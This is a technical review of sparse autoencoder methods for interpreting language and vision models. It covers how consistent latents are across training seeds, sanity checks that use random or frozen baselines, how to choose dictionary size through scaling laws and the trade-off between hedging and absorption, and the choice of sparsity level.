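Paulo and Belrose picked 0.7 after plotting how the share of matched latents changed with the cut-off. Pairs on which the two matchings agreed had an average cosine of 0.72, and the rest averaged 0.33, so there were two fairly distinct groups. But 0.72 is so close to the cut-off that moving it slightly could change the number of matched latents a good deal. The 0.7 cut-off is now a convention that most users take from earlier papers. Gerasimov and colleagues credit it to Leask and colleagues, and Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, take it from Paulo and Belrose.

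Gerasimov and colleagues varied the cut-off and found that a stricter one left fewer stable latents in every type of SAE they tried, but the ranking of the types stayed the same. Comparisons between types at a single cut-off are therefore safer to rely on than the percentages of stable latents. The choice between nearest neighbours and the Hungarian algorithm hardly mattered in their data.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, asked a harder question, which is whether matched latents do the same thing inside the model. Li used two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn images into vectors. The test removes one latent's contribution at some layer, runs the remaining layers, and records the change in the output, δ. It then does the same with the matched latent from an SAE with another seed, which gives δ′. The error is

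ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

summed over a set of images, and a pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. A match that causes the right change at half the strength only just passes.

| Setting | Pairs tested | Both cosines above 0.7 | Pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 2,560 | 512 | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 2,560 | 1,338 | 1,057 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many latents | 2,560 | 2,016 | 1,790 (70%) |

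Every pair that passed had both cosines above 0.7, so the usual cut-off excluded none of them. But it also let through many pairs that behave differently, including 208 of the 512 in the first setting. The two cut-offs Li fitted to predict the outcome in a separate development setting were 0.71 for the encoder and 0.96 for the decoder. If that holds for language models, the customary 0.7 is about right for the encoder and much too lenient for the decoder. Li's limit of 0.25 is also a choice. In the first setting, 7.5% of pairs pass with a limit of 0.1 and 16% with a limit of 0.5.

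Similar directions aren't enough, because two latents can point the same way and fire on different inputs, such as one only on legal text and the other only on computer code. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two latents can have a cosine of 1 between their directions and no overlap in activity, or the reverse. Li tested this by shuffling the encoder vectors within an SAE while leaving the decoder unchanged. All 640 pairs tested had a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but none passed.

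One-to-one matching also works poorly when one SAE splits something across several latents that another SAE represents with one. Suvorikova and colleagues handle this with optimal transport, which can divide a latent among several partners in proportion to its activity. In a tiny language model, for instance, 98.75% of one latent's activity went to a latent in another SAE with the same top words ("mom", "dad" and "my"), but this made up only 55% of the second latent's activity. Splitting doesn't explain most of Li's failures, though. Replacing the single match with a combination of up to eight latents raised the number of passes in the third setting only from 1,790 to 1,795.

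### How much a new seed changes

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs of about 32,000 latents with different seeds on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only 42% of the latents were shared. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%. These results give a baseline for judging the effects of other settings. If someone changes both the learning rate and the seed on that Pythia layer, and 42% of the latents are still shared, the learning rate has had no visible effect on this measure.

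They then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia layer. About 35% of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and this share seemed to level off well above zero as SAEs were added. Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but its similarity to the latent it was paired with in the other SAE was only 0.10.

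Using the same seed hides this variation but doesn't remove it. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Another group had used those SAEs to match latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, and Paulo and Belrose think the group's good results probably depended on the shared seed. For the same reason, comparisons between Gemma Scope SAEs with different L0 values may look more stable than they should.

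The overlap between seeds depends heavily on the type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap for ReLU and Gated SAEs (another type trained with an L1 penalty) than for TopK, even at similar sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same ordering in a much larger study of GPT-2, which used 96 seeds for TopK. They estimated how often each latent reappeared under other seeds. The table shows SAEs with an L0 of about 60. Explained variance is one minus the normalised reconstruction error, so higher is better.

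| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Reappear in at least 95% of seeds | Reappear in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

ReLU SAEs are more stable than TopK SAEs but reconstruct worse. Part of the difference in stability remains when reconstruction is similar, since a TopK SAE with k = 32 reconstructed slightly better than a ReLU SAE with an L0 of 91 but was still less stable.

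Song and colleagues found the opposite order on Pythia-160M. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs were the most consistent, at about 0.80 on their measure, and standard ReLU SAEs scored lower. They tuned each design separately and kept the settings that gave the most consistent latents, so 0.80 is what careful tuning can achieve. Their average also includes every latent, which lowered the ReLU SAE's score because many of its latents almost never fired. Either difference could explain the disagreement, but nobody seems to have run both measures on the same SAEs.

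### Unstable latents and what they contribute

A low overlap would matter less if the latents that change between seeds had very little effect. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by switching off stable latents (those that reappear in at least 95% of other seeds) and unstable ones (at most 5%). Unstable latents fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%, so the team switched off four times as many of them. This still harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than switching off the stable latents did.

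Unstable latents also tend to respond to spelling, such as words that begin with "Tro". The word "substring" appears in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents, while "phrase" appears in 4%, compared with 32% for stable latents. Suvorikova and colleagues found a related pattern with their transport measure. The least active latents together had 10% of the total activity but accounted for 28% to 40% of the difference between seeds.

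As a group, unstable latents occupy a similar region of the activation space in every SAE, even though their individual directions differ, so they are not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen in a synthetic experiment with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 of them spread out freely and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs with different seeds found the 80 almost every time. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can describe the same plane, and each seed led to a different set.

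In GPT-2 the shared region is far bigger than a plane. By the team's measure of effective dimension, unstable latents span about 60% of the space, or about 460 of 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable latents. Even a random 460-dimensional subspace would contain 60% of the squared length of a typical direction, so some overlap between seeds is expected. Just a few leading directions from one seed also described the unstable latents of other seeds well, which is better evidence for a shared region.

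These results support claims about an SAE as a whole, such as how well it reconstructs a layer, and many claims about latents that reappear under other seeds. They give little support to a claim about one latent from one SAE, since half of the latents in the main GPT-2 setup reappeared in fewer than 95% of other runs. A latent with a small effect on average prediction can still be important, because switching off one that represented something rare and dangerous would hardly change the average loss. Even if a latent lies in a reproducible region, its label may not be reproducible.

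Researchers who can train several SAEs have a partial remedy. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from different seeds, removed near-duplicates, kept the most reproducible ones and tuned the resulting SAE on about 2 million tokens. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE, but the tuning made some of its latents less reproducible, which suggests that unstable directions help somewhat with reconstruction.

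### Consistency as a goal

Song and colleagues argue that papers should report consistency between seeds as routinely as reconstruction error and sparsity. If latents change with every run, other groups can't replicate a finding about one of them, and researchers have to interpret each new SAE from scratch. Researchers who steer a model or remove a concept with a particular latent also assume that the latent is more than an accident of training. Song and colleagues' consistency measure tracks meaning to some extent. When a language model rated the similarity of matched latents' descriptions from 1 to 10, pairs with cosines above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs with the lowest cosines averaged 1.7.

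They also answer several objections. One is that an SAE is only a useful way of dividing up activations, so there is no single right answer to converge on. They reply that a useful division is more valuable if it is stable. Another objection is that too much concern with stability could stifle exploration. They accept single runs for early exploration but want more for claims about causes or safety, which seems reasonable.

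Consistency does not measure correctness. In one of their synthetic tests, SAEs with 160 latents for 80 true features matched the true features at 0.95 but each other at only 0.77, because the spare latents allowed several good solutions. Conversely, two SAEs with the same random, frozen dictionary would score a perfect 1 for consistency without having learned any directions. Rare features also matched less well, with an average cosine of 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most common.

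Jedryszek and Crook tried to make SAEs more consistent across seeds by penalizing the squared size of their weights, a standard technique in machine learning. On TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, this raised the share of live latents that reappeared across three seeds from under 2% to about 35%. But about 90% of the latents died. In the SAE they examined most closely, 1,699 of 16,384 survived, so the number of shared latents roughly doubled, from at most 330 to perhaps 600. The starting share was also far below the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found on a larger Pythia model, which left unusual room for improvement.

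The penalty also seemed to help with steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations to push the model's output towards a concept. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%. But the comparison leaves out 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalised SAE, which had no valid description. Counting them all as failures would lower the rate to 8.0%. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary. They could have tested this by training an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents, but they did not.

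### SAEs with random parts

The other baseline shows how well poor latents can score. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* begins with artificial data, where the true features are known. The team built 100-dimensional activation vectors from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 directions active at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was possible. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (which train nested dictionaries of several sizes) recovered almost none. Only three of the 3,200 features had a BatchTopK latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. These three designs still explained about 67% of the variance.

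In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in one in 316,000. All four designs reached an explained variance of 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. The ranking was similar on SynthSAEBench, where features are correlated. TopK therefore recovered the true features best in these tests, even though it was among the least stable types on GPT-2.

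For real language models, the team built three baselines that each prevent part of the SAE from learning freely:

- Frozen Decoder keeps the dictionary directions at their random starting values, so only the encoder and biases learn.
- Frozen Encoder keeps the encoder vectors random, so the SAE learns only its thresholds and its decoder.
- Soft-Frozen Decoder lets each direction move, as long as its cosine with its random start stays at or above 0.8.

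The main measures were explained variance, interpretability, single-latent probing and causal editing. A causal edit might replace latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", so that the model places Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. These are the averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

| SAE | Explained variance | Single-latent probing | Causal editing |
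|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |

The automated interpretability score was 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one, from a single run. The team's conclusion that the baselines match trained SAEs is a little strong, because its headline figures take the best baseline for each measure and no single baseline did well on all of them. Across two models and three layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Training clearly helps, but it adds worryingly little to some scores, especially probing.

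The soft-frozen baseline, which did best on reconstruction and editing, is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a new direction perpendicular to it, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The team calculates that these latents have practically no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with a given true feature, but 0.6 is still far above chance in 2,304 dimensions. Even with a minimum cosine of 0.95, a latent could reach 0.31, though explained variance fell to 0.691 and causal editing to 0.681, while probing barely changed. The Frozen Decoder is stricter, so it is the better test of whether learned directions matter. By that test, they matter for reconstruction and editing, and much less for probing.

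The team also noticed that after only 5% of training, one JumpReLU SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80, close to its final 0.86, while most of its directions had barely moved. If SAEs often make most of their progress while still close to their random starting point, that might help explain why different seeds lead to different latents.

### Tests that separate trained from random

The team presents its result as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. Chanin reads it similarly and cites it as a reason to audit the metrics. The probing gap of 0.029 between the trained SAE and the Frozen Decoder is below Chanin's threshold of 0.035 for single runs. Chanin's audit also concludes that two other SAEBench metrics, which test whether removing latents removes a concept or a spurious correlation, should not be used at their standard settings.

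Some tests do separate learned latents from random ones. *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of clinical-trial prediction, used an untrained dictionary of random directions. It scored each feature on passages written for a different feature's name, where a specific feature should do badly. Accuracy was 2% to 4% for SAE latents and 36% to 66% for random directions and ordinary neurons, which are active on almost any text. Li's ablation test matched trained latents to an SAE with random directions, and none of the 3,200 such pairs in each setting passed. This second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because random directions in hundreds of dimensions are almost never close to a given direction.

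Consistency between seeds can also reveal when a model has no learned structure to find. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs trained on language models with random weights often get interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those from trained models. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their seed experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. Some latents still got convincing descriptions, but the share of latents that were stable across seeds fell sharply over a wide range of cut-offs.

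*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* recommends training all three frozen baselines alongside any new SAE design, using the same data and settings and, if possible, several seeds. Each SAE in the paper took about 12 hours to train on one A100 GPU. At that rate, training one SAE and its three baselines with three seeds each would take about 144 GPU-hours, and repeating that for five values of one setting would take about 720.

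## Dictionary size

Nobody knows how many features a language model uses, so researchers can't set the size of a dictionary by counting them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, distinguishes the dictionary size, which is a hyperparameter, from the number of features, which is unknown. Researchers tend to give the dictionary 4 to 32 latents for every entry in the activation vector, round to powers of two (16k, 32k, 65k or 131k latents), and assume that a wider dictionary is better if they have the resources to train it.

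### Reasons behind the usual sizes

Researchers sometimes report an expansion factor without giving a reason for it. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) takes its training procedure from Anthropic and uses an expansion factor of four. In the same sentence, the researchers explain that they tried several values of λ and kept the one that put L0 nearest 50, but they don't explain why they chose an expansion factor of four.

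When researchers do test the expansion factor, the value they choose depends on what they measure. *ELROND* (2026), a study of image generators, tried six factors from 1 to 32 at k = 32. Going from 2,048 latents to 65,536 raised the number that ever fired from 1,497 to 9,228, but the share that fired fell from 73% to 14%. The team chose a factor of 1 as the most efficient. The share fell at every step, so this criterion would have favoured the smallest size whatever the range. Some latents may never have fired because the training set had only 50,000 vectors, fewer than the number of latents in the largest dictionary. *Med-SegLens* (2026), a study of medical images, tried 8, 16 and 32 and chose 16, because the smallest dictionary gave broad, less interpretable latents and the largest had many dead ones.

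The expansion factor is also a doubtful unit. It makes sense only if models with longer activation vectors use proportionally more features, and superposition gives little reason to expect that. *SynthSAEBench* estimates that when N features point in random directions in D dimensions, the largest cosine between one feature and any other grows roughly as √(ln N / D). With 768 dimensions, going from 16,384 features to 1.6 million raises this overlap by only about a fifth. The length of the activation vector therefore barely limits the number of features.

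Hardware partly justifies dictionary sizes that are powers of two, because GPUs multiply matrices fastest when the dimensions are multiples of a fairly small power of two, such as 64 or 128. But the dictionary size needn't be a power of two to meet that condition. For example, 24,576, which is 32 times GPT-2 Small's width of 768, is a multiple of 128. Choosing a power of two can also conflict with the habit of choosing a round expansion factor. On Gemma 2 2B, 16,384 latents give an expansion factor of 7.1. Doubling the dictionary size is convenient for sweeps and for comparison with published SAEs, but it has no bearing on how many latents a model needs.

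There is evidence that wider dictionaries are better. Gao and colleagues found that more latents generally improved reconstruction, next-token prediction, the accuracy of simple explanations and the recovery of 61 labelled concepts, and that larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error. The labelled-concept result calls for caution because the test keeps the best latent for each concept, and a larger dictionary offers more candidates.

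### Scaling laws

Scaling laws can be used to choose a dictionary size for a given compute budget. Anthropic described the method in April 2024, using one layer of a four-layer model. The compute needed to train an SAE is roughly proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps. The team varied both, holding the learning rate, batch size and other settings fixed, and looked for the combination with the lowest loss at each level of compute. Extrapolating the trend in those combinations predicts a good size for a run that would take too much compute to sweep.

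Gao and colleagues fitted formulas of this kind to TopK SAEs on GPT-4. When they trained for the lowest error at a given cost, the result was

L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056·C^(−0.084)

where L is the normalised reconstruction error and C is the compute, as a fraction of what GPT-4's own pretraining took. When they trained until the error stopped improving, they got a formula in the number of latents n and the sparsity k:

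L(n, k) = exp(α + β₁ ln k + β₂ ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

with α = −0.50, β₁ = 0.26, β₂ = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. At k = 32 this reduces to about

L = 1.49·n^(−0.163) + 0.20

which gives an error of 0.51 with 16,384 latents, 0.42 with 131,072 and 0.36 with a million. According to the fit, no number of latents will remove the last 0.20 at that k.

In the second formula, the error keeps falling as n grows, so there is no best size. A best size exists only under a fixed compute budget, where a wider dictionary is trained for fewer steps. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for convergence grew as n^0.65, so doubling the dictionary size roughly triples the compute needed to train it to convergence.

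This method optimises the training loss. Anthropic called the loss a useful proxy, but warned that its link to the usefulness of latents "is imperfect and may break down at sufficient scale". Gao and colleagues call choosing a size this way "arguably unprincipled". They point out that a wider dictionary reaches a low error more easily, because choosing 32 latents from a longer list can carry more information.

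The loss can also barely change when SAEs differ in ways that matter. Anthropic mentions cases where halving the dictionary and doubling the training time, with about the same total compute, changed the squared error and the L1 term by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%. A scaling law based on the loss would rate those two SAEs as nearly equal. The dictionary size n also doesn't show how many latents are in use. According to Gao and colleagues, only 12 million of the 34 million latents in one Anthropic SAE were alive.

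### Hedging and absorption

A toy model illustrates the problems with dictionaries that are too small or too large. In it, the feature "animal" points along (1, 0) and "dog" along (0, 1). "Dog" is present in 20% of the cases where "animal" is, and never without it. The activation vector is therefore (1, 1) for dogs and (1, 0) for other animals.

If the dictionary has only one latent, that latent could represent "animal" exactly and ignore "dog", for an average squared error of 0.20. Tilting it to (0.97, 0.23) adds a small error on other animals but reduces the error on dogs, so the average falls to 0.15. Training minimizes this error, so it produces the mixture. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained a one-latent SAE on data with these proportions and got almost the same tilt. A larger sparsity penalty didn't help, because the latent fires on the same inputs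 either way. Features that are merely correlated can also merge, although a strong enough penalty sometimes prevents it.

An SAE with two latents could learn (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both would fire on dogs. It could instead learn (1, 1) for dogs and turn the "animal" latent off whenever a dog appears, which is called absorption. Reconstruction is still perfect, and the sparsity loss is lower because only one latent fires on each animal. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that, in general, as a specific latent takes over more of a general feature, the sparsity loss falls and reconstruction stays perfect. Someone reading the top examples of the "animal" latent would see only animals and couldn't tell that dogs were missing. Karvonen and colleagues describe a latent for words starting with S that might fire on 95% of such words and miss an arbitrary 5%.

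Wide dictionaries also split features, using several specific latents where a narrower dictionary uses one. Splitting is useful if it draws a new distinction. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) cites a less useful case, an SAE with dozens of latents for the letter P in different contexts.

Better training won't make these problems go away. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* shows, in an idealised model, that the objective itself can reward merging and splitting, even without any limits from finite data or imperfect optimisation. Changing the width mostly trades one problem for the other, since a narrower dictionary has less absorption and more hedging. (Too low an L0 also merges features, as the next section explains.)

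To measure hedging in a real model, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, added 64 new latents to each and continued training. They measured how far the old latents moved along the new latents' directions. They compared this with movement along random directions and with a copy that got no new latents. If an old latent had been representing part of a missing feature, it should lose that part once the feature has its own latent. In one case, the old latent that lost the most to a new latent for CSS stylesheets was one for "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link to stylesheets.

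The tested dictionaries ranged from 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging was much worse at 4,096 latents and below, and it never reached zero. Part of the decline at larger widths may come from the measure itself, which averages over all the old latents. Adding 64 latents enlarges a 128-latent dictionary by half but the largest one by only about a thousandth, so most of the old latents in the largest dictionary would have little to do with any of the new ones.

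### Sensitivity, benchmarks and unlearning

If wide dictionaries have more absorption, their latents should fail to activate on more of the cases they seem to represent. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They took 15 passages that activate a latent, had a language model write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated the latent. A latent that activates on eight of the ten has a sensitivity of 0.8.

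Across 29 Gemma Scope SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 at 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 at one million. The trend held after controlling for how often latents fire. It also appeared in smaller SAEs of seven types on two models, compared at an L0 near 80.

A blind check tested whether the language model had written poor imitations of a latent's real examples. People rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that had activated it. A wide SAE's latent could still follow a narrower rule than either the people or the language model noticed, in which case it would be correct for the latent not to activate.

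The comparison also leaves out many latents. Tian and colleagues required 15 examples per latent from 2 million tokens, and dropped latents that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their examples. These filters removed 51% of latents in the 65,000-latent dictionary and 79% in the million-latent one. If the excluded latents are less sensitive, which is plausible but untested, the real gap is larger.

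Benchmark results are similarly mixed. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and also tested Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million. They found that wider dictionaries reconstruct better and have more interpretable latents, but can be worse at isolating a concept. The evidence on isolation is weaker because it relies partly on the two metrics that Chanin advises against using at their standard settings.

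Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) found in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* that the benefit of a larger dictionary for unlearning depended on the model. They taught four models facts about invented authors, then suppressed the latents most specific to one author. They divided the damage to that author's facts by the damage to the other authors' facts, so a ratio above 1 means that the target author's facts were damaged more.

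| Latents | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 2.34 | 2.55 | 1.08 | 3.08 |
| 16K | 2.17 | 2.62 | 4.32 | 4.35 |
| 64K | 2.03 | 3.48 | 5.52 | 6.06 |

Expansion factor doesn't explain the pattern. GPT-2 Large scored 4.32 at a factor of 12.8, while GPT-2 Small scored 2.27 at 10.7. A better ratio also doesn't always mean less damage to the facts to be kept. On Llama, suppression raised median perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on those facts by 3.0 with the smallest dictionary and 23.8 with the largest. The ratio improved because perplexity on the target facts rose even more.

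A bigger problem with reading this as an effect of width is that the wider SAEs may simply have been less sparse. The paper's appendix defines the sparsity penalty as λ times the mean activity. If that mean runs over latents, going from 4K to 64K weakens the penalty on each unit of activity 16-fold. For the GPT-2 models, Hatua and colleagues also divided λ by 16, which would make the total reduction 256-fold. They don't report L0, which would show whether sparsity changed. Lower sparsity can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-2 Small had the same schedule and didn't improve.

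Synthetic data could separate these effects, but the main benchmark keeps the width fixed. *SynthSAEBench* has 16,384 true features and recommends 4,096 latents, on the grounds that SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than there are features. The best SAEs reached an F1 score of about 0.88 at detecting their matched features, compared with 0.97 for classifiers trained on labels. Hedging is a likely cause, but it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the narrow dictionary without results at other widths. More latents wouldn't necessarily close the gap. In the experiment from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* described earlier, the dictionary had exactly as many latents as features, and most designs still recovered few of the features.

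### Whether there is a right size

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that no width yields a set of latents that is both complete and made of basic, indivisible parts. This challenges the assumption in the discussion above that a correct width exists.

To show that narrow dictionaries are incomplete, Leask and colleagues added latents from wider SAEs to narrower ones, using eight GPT-2 SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents and two SAEs from Gemma Scope. Some latents lowered the reconstruction error, so they carried information that the narrower SAE lacked. Others raised it, because the narrower SAE already had similar latents and the additions duplicated their contribution. Latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the narrower SAE tended to be new. Leask and colleagues chose this cut-off by exploring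 their GPT-2 SAEs, and used 0.4 for Gemma Scope. Later papers borrowed the 0.7 cut-off for feature matching.

To show that the latents of wide dictionaries can be broken into simpler parts, researchers trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The second SAE represented each direction as a sum of about four of its own 2,304 latents. The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, split into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, electricity, German things and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The second SAE's latents also resembled those of an ordinary SAE of about the same size.

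The case for incompleteness is the stronger of the two. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the wide dictionary's latent directions, so its breakdown of them leaves out nearly half. A different width or sparsity for that SAE might also have divided Einstein differently. Still, anyone who believes in a single correct width would have to explain why latents at one size decompose so readily into latents at another. Leask and colleagues advise choosing the size for the task at hand, and say that their methods don't identify that size.

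### Matryoshka SAEs and description length

Matryoshka SAEs train several nested dictionaries at once instead of committing to one size. The first 128 latents might have to reconstruct the activation vector on their own, then the first 512, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss is summed over all the sizes. In the toy example, an "animal" latent in the innermost dictionary can't switch off for dogs, because that dictionary has no "dog" latent to represent them instead.

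The user now has to choose a list of sizes. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) either fixes the list before training or draws it at random for each batch. *SynthSAEBench* uses 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096, while Chanin and colleagues use 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768. Both lists start at 128 and mostly increase by factors of four, which seems to be becoming another convention.

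The inner dictionaries are also narrow SAEs, so hedging affects them. Chanin and colleagues therefore gave each level its own weight in the loss. In a toy model with one general and three specific features, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level made hedging and absorption nearly cancel out. On Gemma 2 2B, they tried several ratios between the weights of neighbouring levels, with ten seeds each. A ratio of about 0.75 beat both an ordinary Matryoshka SAE (a ratio of 1) and a plain SAE (0) on probing, feature splitting and one test of disentanglement. Higher ratios did better on another test of disentanglement, for reasons they don't fully understand. They show that a single weight per level can't always balance hedging and absorption for every feature.

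Matryoshka SAEs did best on most of the concept tests in *SAEBench* and had the most accurate latents on *SynthSAEBench*, despite poor reconstruction. Their lead in *SAEBench* grew with width, but Tian and colleagues found that their sensitivity also falls as they get wider, so the outermost size still matters. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), nesting does not guarantee that another training run will produce the same latents.

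Ayonrinde and colleagues take a different approach and treat an SAE as a way of compressing activations. To send one vector to somebody who has the decoder, we must name each active latent and give its value. With D latents and B bits per value, this takes at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ D)

bits. A wider dictionary lowers L0 but makes each latent more expensive to name. Among SAEs with the same reconstruction error, the best is the one with the shortest message. Bloom's SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2, with an L0 of 65, 25,000 latents and 7 bits per value, needs 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 original entries at the same precision takes 5,376.

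At the other extreme, Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for a dictionary with one latent for every possible 128-token text. They seem to have multiplied the two terms in the bracket (7 × 1,999) by mistake. The formula adds them, which gives 2,006 bits. Bloom's SAE still needs fewer bits than that, but the difference is much smaller.

The formula also penalizes width only lightly. Doubling Bloom's dictionary would add one bit per active latent, or 65 bits, which would be offset if L0 fell from 65 to 62 at the same error. Description length is more useful as a guard against splitting. Suppose two features each occur 10% of the time. Giving their combination its own latent always lowers L0. If the features are independent, though, the extra latent lengthens the message slightly, from 0.94 to 0.95 bits. If they occur together 8% of the time, it shortens the message to 0.69 bits and is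 worth having.

On images of handwritten digits, the shortest description came from an SAE whose latents looked like pen strokes. Latents in wider, sparser SAEs resembled whole digits, and those in narrower, denser ones resembled small fragments. The result is appealing, but it comes from a small task where people can see what a sensible part looks like. Choosing an SAE by description length also requires two new settings, the precision of the values and the allowed reconstruction error, and either can change which SAE is chosen.

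### Matching the width to the purpose

The evidence supports different widths for different uses:

| Purpose | Width to prefer | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing activations with reconstructions | As wide as the budget allows | Reconstruction keeps improving, so only cost sets a limit |
| Looking for rare or very specific concepts | Wide | Even very wide dictionaries miss some |
| Catching every case of a broad concept | Moderate, or a Matryoshka SAE | Hedging increases as absorption falls |
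| Removing knowledge from a model | Whatever works best in a test on that model | The main study may have changed sparsity along with width |
| Listing all of a model's features | None known | The list may not be unique |

It is hard to put a number on a "moderate" dictionary size. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was severe at 4,096 latents and below, and sensitivity was clearly lower at a million than at 65,000. That makes 16,000 to 65,000 latents a reasonable starting range for that model. There is no evidence that the same range, or the same expansion factor, suits a model many times larger.

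A convincing sweep would keep L0 fixed, use several seeds and tune the learning rate at each width, since Gao and colleagues found that the highest workable rate falls as 1/√n, where n is the width. *SynthSAEBench* would suit such a sweep because an SAE of the recommended size takes only 15 to 20 minutes to train on one H100 GPU. The true number of features is known to be 16,384, so training SAEs narrower and wider than that would show how hedging gives way to absorption. For real models, Gemma Scope already has SAEs of several widths for some layers, so a researcher who finds an interesting latent in a 16k dictionary can look for it in the 65k one before building on it.

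## Sparsity level

After choosing a dictionary size, a researcher has to decide how many latents should be active on each token, a number called L0. Lowering L0 leaves fewer latents to read but makes reconstruction worse. Most papers have treated this as a trade-off with no right answer, as long as L0 stays fairly low. In a 2026 ICML paper, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that there is a correct L0 and that most public SAEs fall below it. Their evidence is strong for synthetic data and more mixed for language models.

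### Where the usual numbers come from

The view that no L0 is special goes back at least to 2023. Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs with a range of sparsity coefficients and plotted L0 against the share of variance left unexplained, a kind of plot that became a standard way to compare SAE designs. The curve was smooth, and they took the lack of a "bump" or "knee" as some evidence that activations have no single correct sparse decomposition, though they said that confirming this would take many more experiments. A smooth curve could also appear if there were a correct L0 and features varied widely in strength, since each extra latent would then remove a little less error than the one before.

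By May 2024 there was also a rule of thumb for L0, which Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, had seen given as "20-100 for most models". Burget contrasted this with Anthropic's new SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, which averaged fewer than 300 active latents per token. Joseph Bloom replied that "we" had been saying this, but that it might be open to debate. Bloom wrote that the true L0 could be very high, or the right value could depend on model size or context length, and that "we should be careful not to cargo-cult the stat". Neither Burget nor Bloom cited an experiment to support the range.

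Common values of k mostly fall within this range. SAELens defaults to 100, which is also the number used to choose the canonical Gemma Scope SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues used 64 in their main GPT-2 experiments. *Invariant Atoms* (2026), which uses a related method to find sparse directions, defaults to 32, but it tested other values and described 32 as a conservative balance between reconstruction and sparsity.

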